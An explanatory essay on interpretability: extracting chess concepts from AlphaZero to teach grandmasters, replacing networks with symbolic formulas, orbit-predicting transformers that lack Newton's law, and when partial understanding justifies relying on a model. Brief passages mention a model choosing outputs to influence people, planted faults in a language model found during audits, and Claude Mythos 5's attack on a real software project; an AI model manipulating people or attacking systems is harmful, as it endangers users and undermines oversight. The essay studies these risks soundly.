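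Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one and looked for a direction v in the activations that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the list t moves into the worse one. For example, the preferred continuation might score 2, 3 and 5 along this direction, and the worse one 1, 2 and 2. The researchers favoured directions in which most of the numbers are zero, so that each concept would involve few neurons.

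They then used two tests to discard more than 98% of these concepts. The first, which required an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to learn each concept from examples, eliminated 97.6%. The second tested for novelty by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and it eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

Each grandmaster first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

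| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move justifies the seemingly wasted time because it weakens the defence of Black's king. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

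The gains are encouraging, but the experiment was small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. With about four puzzles per concept in each round, a single puzzle could decide whether a score rose or fell. No comparison group of grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. They did run this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from the concept examples than from random positions. The scoring may also have missed some learning, since *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

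After the lessons, four of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the puzzles, so anyone who just wanted AlphaZero's move would do better to run AlphaZero. The researchers also couldn't put the concepts fully into words, and they say it may not be obvious what the examples of one concept have in common.

The lessons also relied on AlphaZero's outputs, since the grandmasters learned from the moves it had chosen. That is harmless in chess, but if a model might choose its outputs to influence people, teaching from them would bring back the danger that microscope AI is supposed to remove.

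### Replacing a network with a formula

Sometimes the knowledge in a network fits into a short formula, which can then do the network's job. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used networks that represent each object separately and pass lists of numbers, called messages, between them. Their method has four steps:

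1. Train the network with a penalty that encourages it to use only a few numbers in each message.
2. Search for a short formula that reproduces the messages, and another that reproduces what the network does with their sum.
3. Replace those parts of the network with the formulas.
4. Adjust the constants in the formulas to fit the original data.

Handling the parts separately makes the search much easier. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, compared with only two billion formulas when searching for one at a time.

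The researchers first tested whether the messages matched known forces between simulated particles, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no relationship. With the penalty, R² was at least 0.977 for springs and for two kinds of orbital force, but below 0.01 for electric charges. In ordinary networks, with no restriction on the messages, it never exceeded 0.04. The networks were readable mainly because the researchers had designed them to be, and that design did not work for electric charges.

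They then turned to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the network had to predict how dense the matter around each halo is from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The researchers extracted this formula:

density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M), where e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

Here M is the halo's mass, Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of neighbour j, and the Cs are constants. Heavier and closer neighbours count for more, as one would expect. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula designed by hand.

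To see how the network and the formula handled unfamiliar cases, the researchers repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of halos. They got a formula of the same form.

| Average error | Halos used in training | Densest halos, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on the familiar halos and 37% lower on the unfamiliar ones. Averaged over all the halos, the network's error would still be slightly lower, at 0.079 against 0.083. But that comparison favours the network, because it trained on most of those halos.

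Using the network for ordinary halos and the formula for the densest would give an average error of 0.069, lower than with either alone. But researchers would have to identify the densest halos without knowing their density, which is what they are trying to predict. If they could, the best use of the formula would be to help them decide when to rely on the network and to replace its predictions when they shouldn't.

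Goodfire reports that a model trained to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments. The company used this finding to build a readable classifier, which generalised better to a separate group of patients than the kinds of biomarker reported in earlier studies. This makes it less likely that the fragment lengths only reflected how one laboratory handled its samples. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the original model's accuracy the classifier kept, which a clinic would need to know to choose between the two.

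### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

A model can also predict very well without containing the knowledge that people hope to extract. Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would learn Newton's law. They trained it to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

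Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the transformer had learned this law, it should have needed little further training to output the force on a planet. The researchers gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

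They then trained it on the forces in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they applied the same search to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

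Anyone who tried to learn physics from the transformer would have learned nonsense, but someone who wanted to use it would have learned that it is reliable for orbits like those in its training data and unreliable as a starting point for other problems in mechanics. Vafa and colleagues found this out by training it on small new tasks and studying how it extended what it had learned to new cases, without reading its activations.

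Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar limit. One of these models, when trained to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. Such a model might be good enough for suggesting legal moves but not for counting pieces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit transformer failed because of how its developers had set it up. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates themselves and added noise during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then used probes to look for two kinds of quantity in the activations:

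| Past positions the transformer could use | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The activations closely matched Newton's forces with two positions, but with 100 they matched Kepler's ellipses instead, and the predictions were more accurate. A developer who wanted the best predictions would therefore choose the transformer that is less useful for learning Newton's law.

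The probes also found forces only because the researchers knew to look for them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that discovering an unknown law would take some further method of searching the activations. As with other probe results, finding the forces in the activations doesn't prove that the transformer uses them.

Knowing that a model predicts a planet's path by continuing the ellipse suggested by its earlier positions is enough to set a limit on the model's use. If another star passes close to the planet and pulls it off that ellipse, an astronomer should distrust the model's prediction, even without a better one to replace it.

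### How much understanding each use needs

The orbit studies suggest that partial understanding of a model can tell people when not to rely on it, even if that understanding can't replace the model. In an invented example, a model reads 1,000 lung scans and gets 900 right. Researchers have found only three of the cues it uses: a hospital marker and two signs in the lungs. The model misreads 50 of the 100 scans that have the marker and 50 of the other 900.

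If radiologists check the 100 scans with a marker and correct every mistake, the number of errors falls from 100 to 50. If the hospital instead stops using the model and relies on the same incomplete knowledge to diagnose patients from the two known signs, it might get only 750 right and make 250 errors, more than twice as many as the model makes when nobody checks it.

Researchers' understanding of large language models is very incomplete. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Nobody could rebuild a model from about 3% of its concepts, but a single finding can justify caution, as the asthma rule did.

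Partial understanding is sometimes enough to replace a model, however. Cranmer and colleagues didn't understand everything in their network, and they say some parts of their formula are hard to interpret. They could replace the network because a formula with seven constants covered most of what the task required. People can replace a model if they have learned enough to do its task without it, which is much more likely for estimating the density of a halo than for translating a novel.

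Guiding reliance and replacing the model compare as follows:

| | Guiding reliance on the model | Replacing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding needed | One cue or limit that affects the outputs, and a way to recognise the cases | Enough to do the whole task |
| Cost of a mistaken finding | Unnecessary checks, or errors that people accept | Wrong decisions wherever people apply the false rule |
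| Speed | The model's own speed, except for cases that people check | Slow research first, then fast decisions by formula or slow ones by people |
| Dangers that remain | Unknown shortcuts, different behaviour outside tests, and outputs chosen for their effects | Misleading findings, errors the model would have avoided, and later deployment of the model |

A mistaken finding could do more harm when people use it in place of the model, but it may also be easier to catch. People can inspect every term of an extracted formula and test it on outside data before they use it. A false belief about a model that stays in use is harder to notice, because the model's outputs may look fine for a long time.

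### Where opacity rules a model out

In some settings, people are unlikely to use a model at all unless they understand it. Amodei points out that people avoid AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses because they can't fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. For mortgages, opacity can be a legal barrier because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

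Mortgage lending and safety-critical uses call for different kinds of knowledge about a model. To give a refused applicant a reason, a lender needs a faithful explanation of each decision, which it could get by replacing the model with one people can read. A list of cases in which the model is unreliable would help the lender but wouldn't explain a refusal. In safety-critical uses, people need a limit on how badly the model can fail. Knowing one shortcut the model uses doesn't provide that limit, and researchers have so far derived accuracy guarantees from a model's mechanisms only for very small networks.

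A lender that satisfies the law with a plausible but unfaithful explanation could end up using its model in more cases than the evidence supports.

### Undiscovered faults and false assurance

Finding one shortcut doesn't show that there are no others. Two teams can estimate how many remain by auditing the model independently and comparing their findings. Suppose the first team finds six shortcuts, the second finds five, and three are the same. The second team found half of the first team's shortcuts, so it probably found about half of all shortcuts, which suggests a total of ten. Together the teams have found eight, leaving about two. This estimate assumes that all shortcuts are equally easy to find. The undiscovered ones are probably harder to find, so the true number is likely to be higher.

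Planted faults can test a whole audit, not just a single explanation method. Hubinger describes an early version in which one researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to work out the change without seeing any of the errors. Amodei reports a later exercise at Anthropic in which several teams found a problem planted in a language model, some with the help of interpretability tools. Natural faults may be harder to find.

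Like exclusions and warnings, partial knowledge can make people less careful with the remaining cases. In the example of 1,000 scans, suppose that before the audit, doctors caught 60 of the model's 100 errors and missed 40. After the audit, they check every scan with a marker and catch all 50 errors there. But they now trust the other scans more and catch only 10 of those 50 errors instead of 30, so they still miss 40 in total. If they checked the other scans even less carefully, they would miss more errors than before the audit. The hospital should therefore also measure errors on the scans without a marker, where it expects no problem.

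The most serious objection to using knowledge of a model to decide when to trust it is that a possibly dangerous model stays in use. An undetected fault in a lung classifier harms only the patients it misdiagnoses, and the hospital can withdraw the model once it notices the fault. A model that acts by itself can do harm before anyone reviews its work, as Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project illustrates. Knowing some of the conditions under which such a model misbehaves is useful, but an unknown condition could cause serious harm the first time it occurs.

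In these cases, the argument for studying a model without deploying it is much stronger. The drawback is that people who learned from the model would do some of the work less well than the model would have. A developer could reduce this loss by using the model only for tasks where people can verify each result before acting on it, though checking would limit how fast the work gets done.
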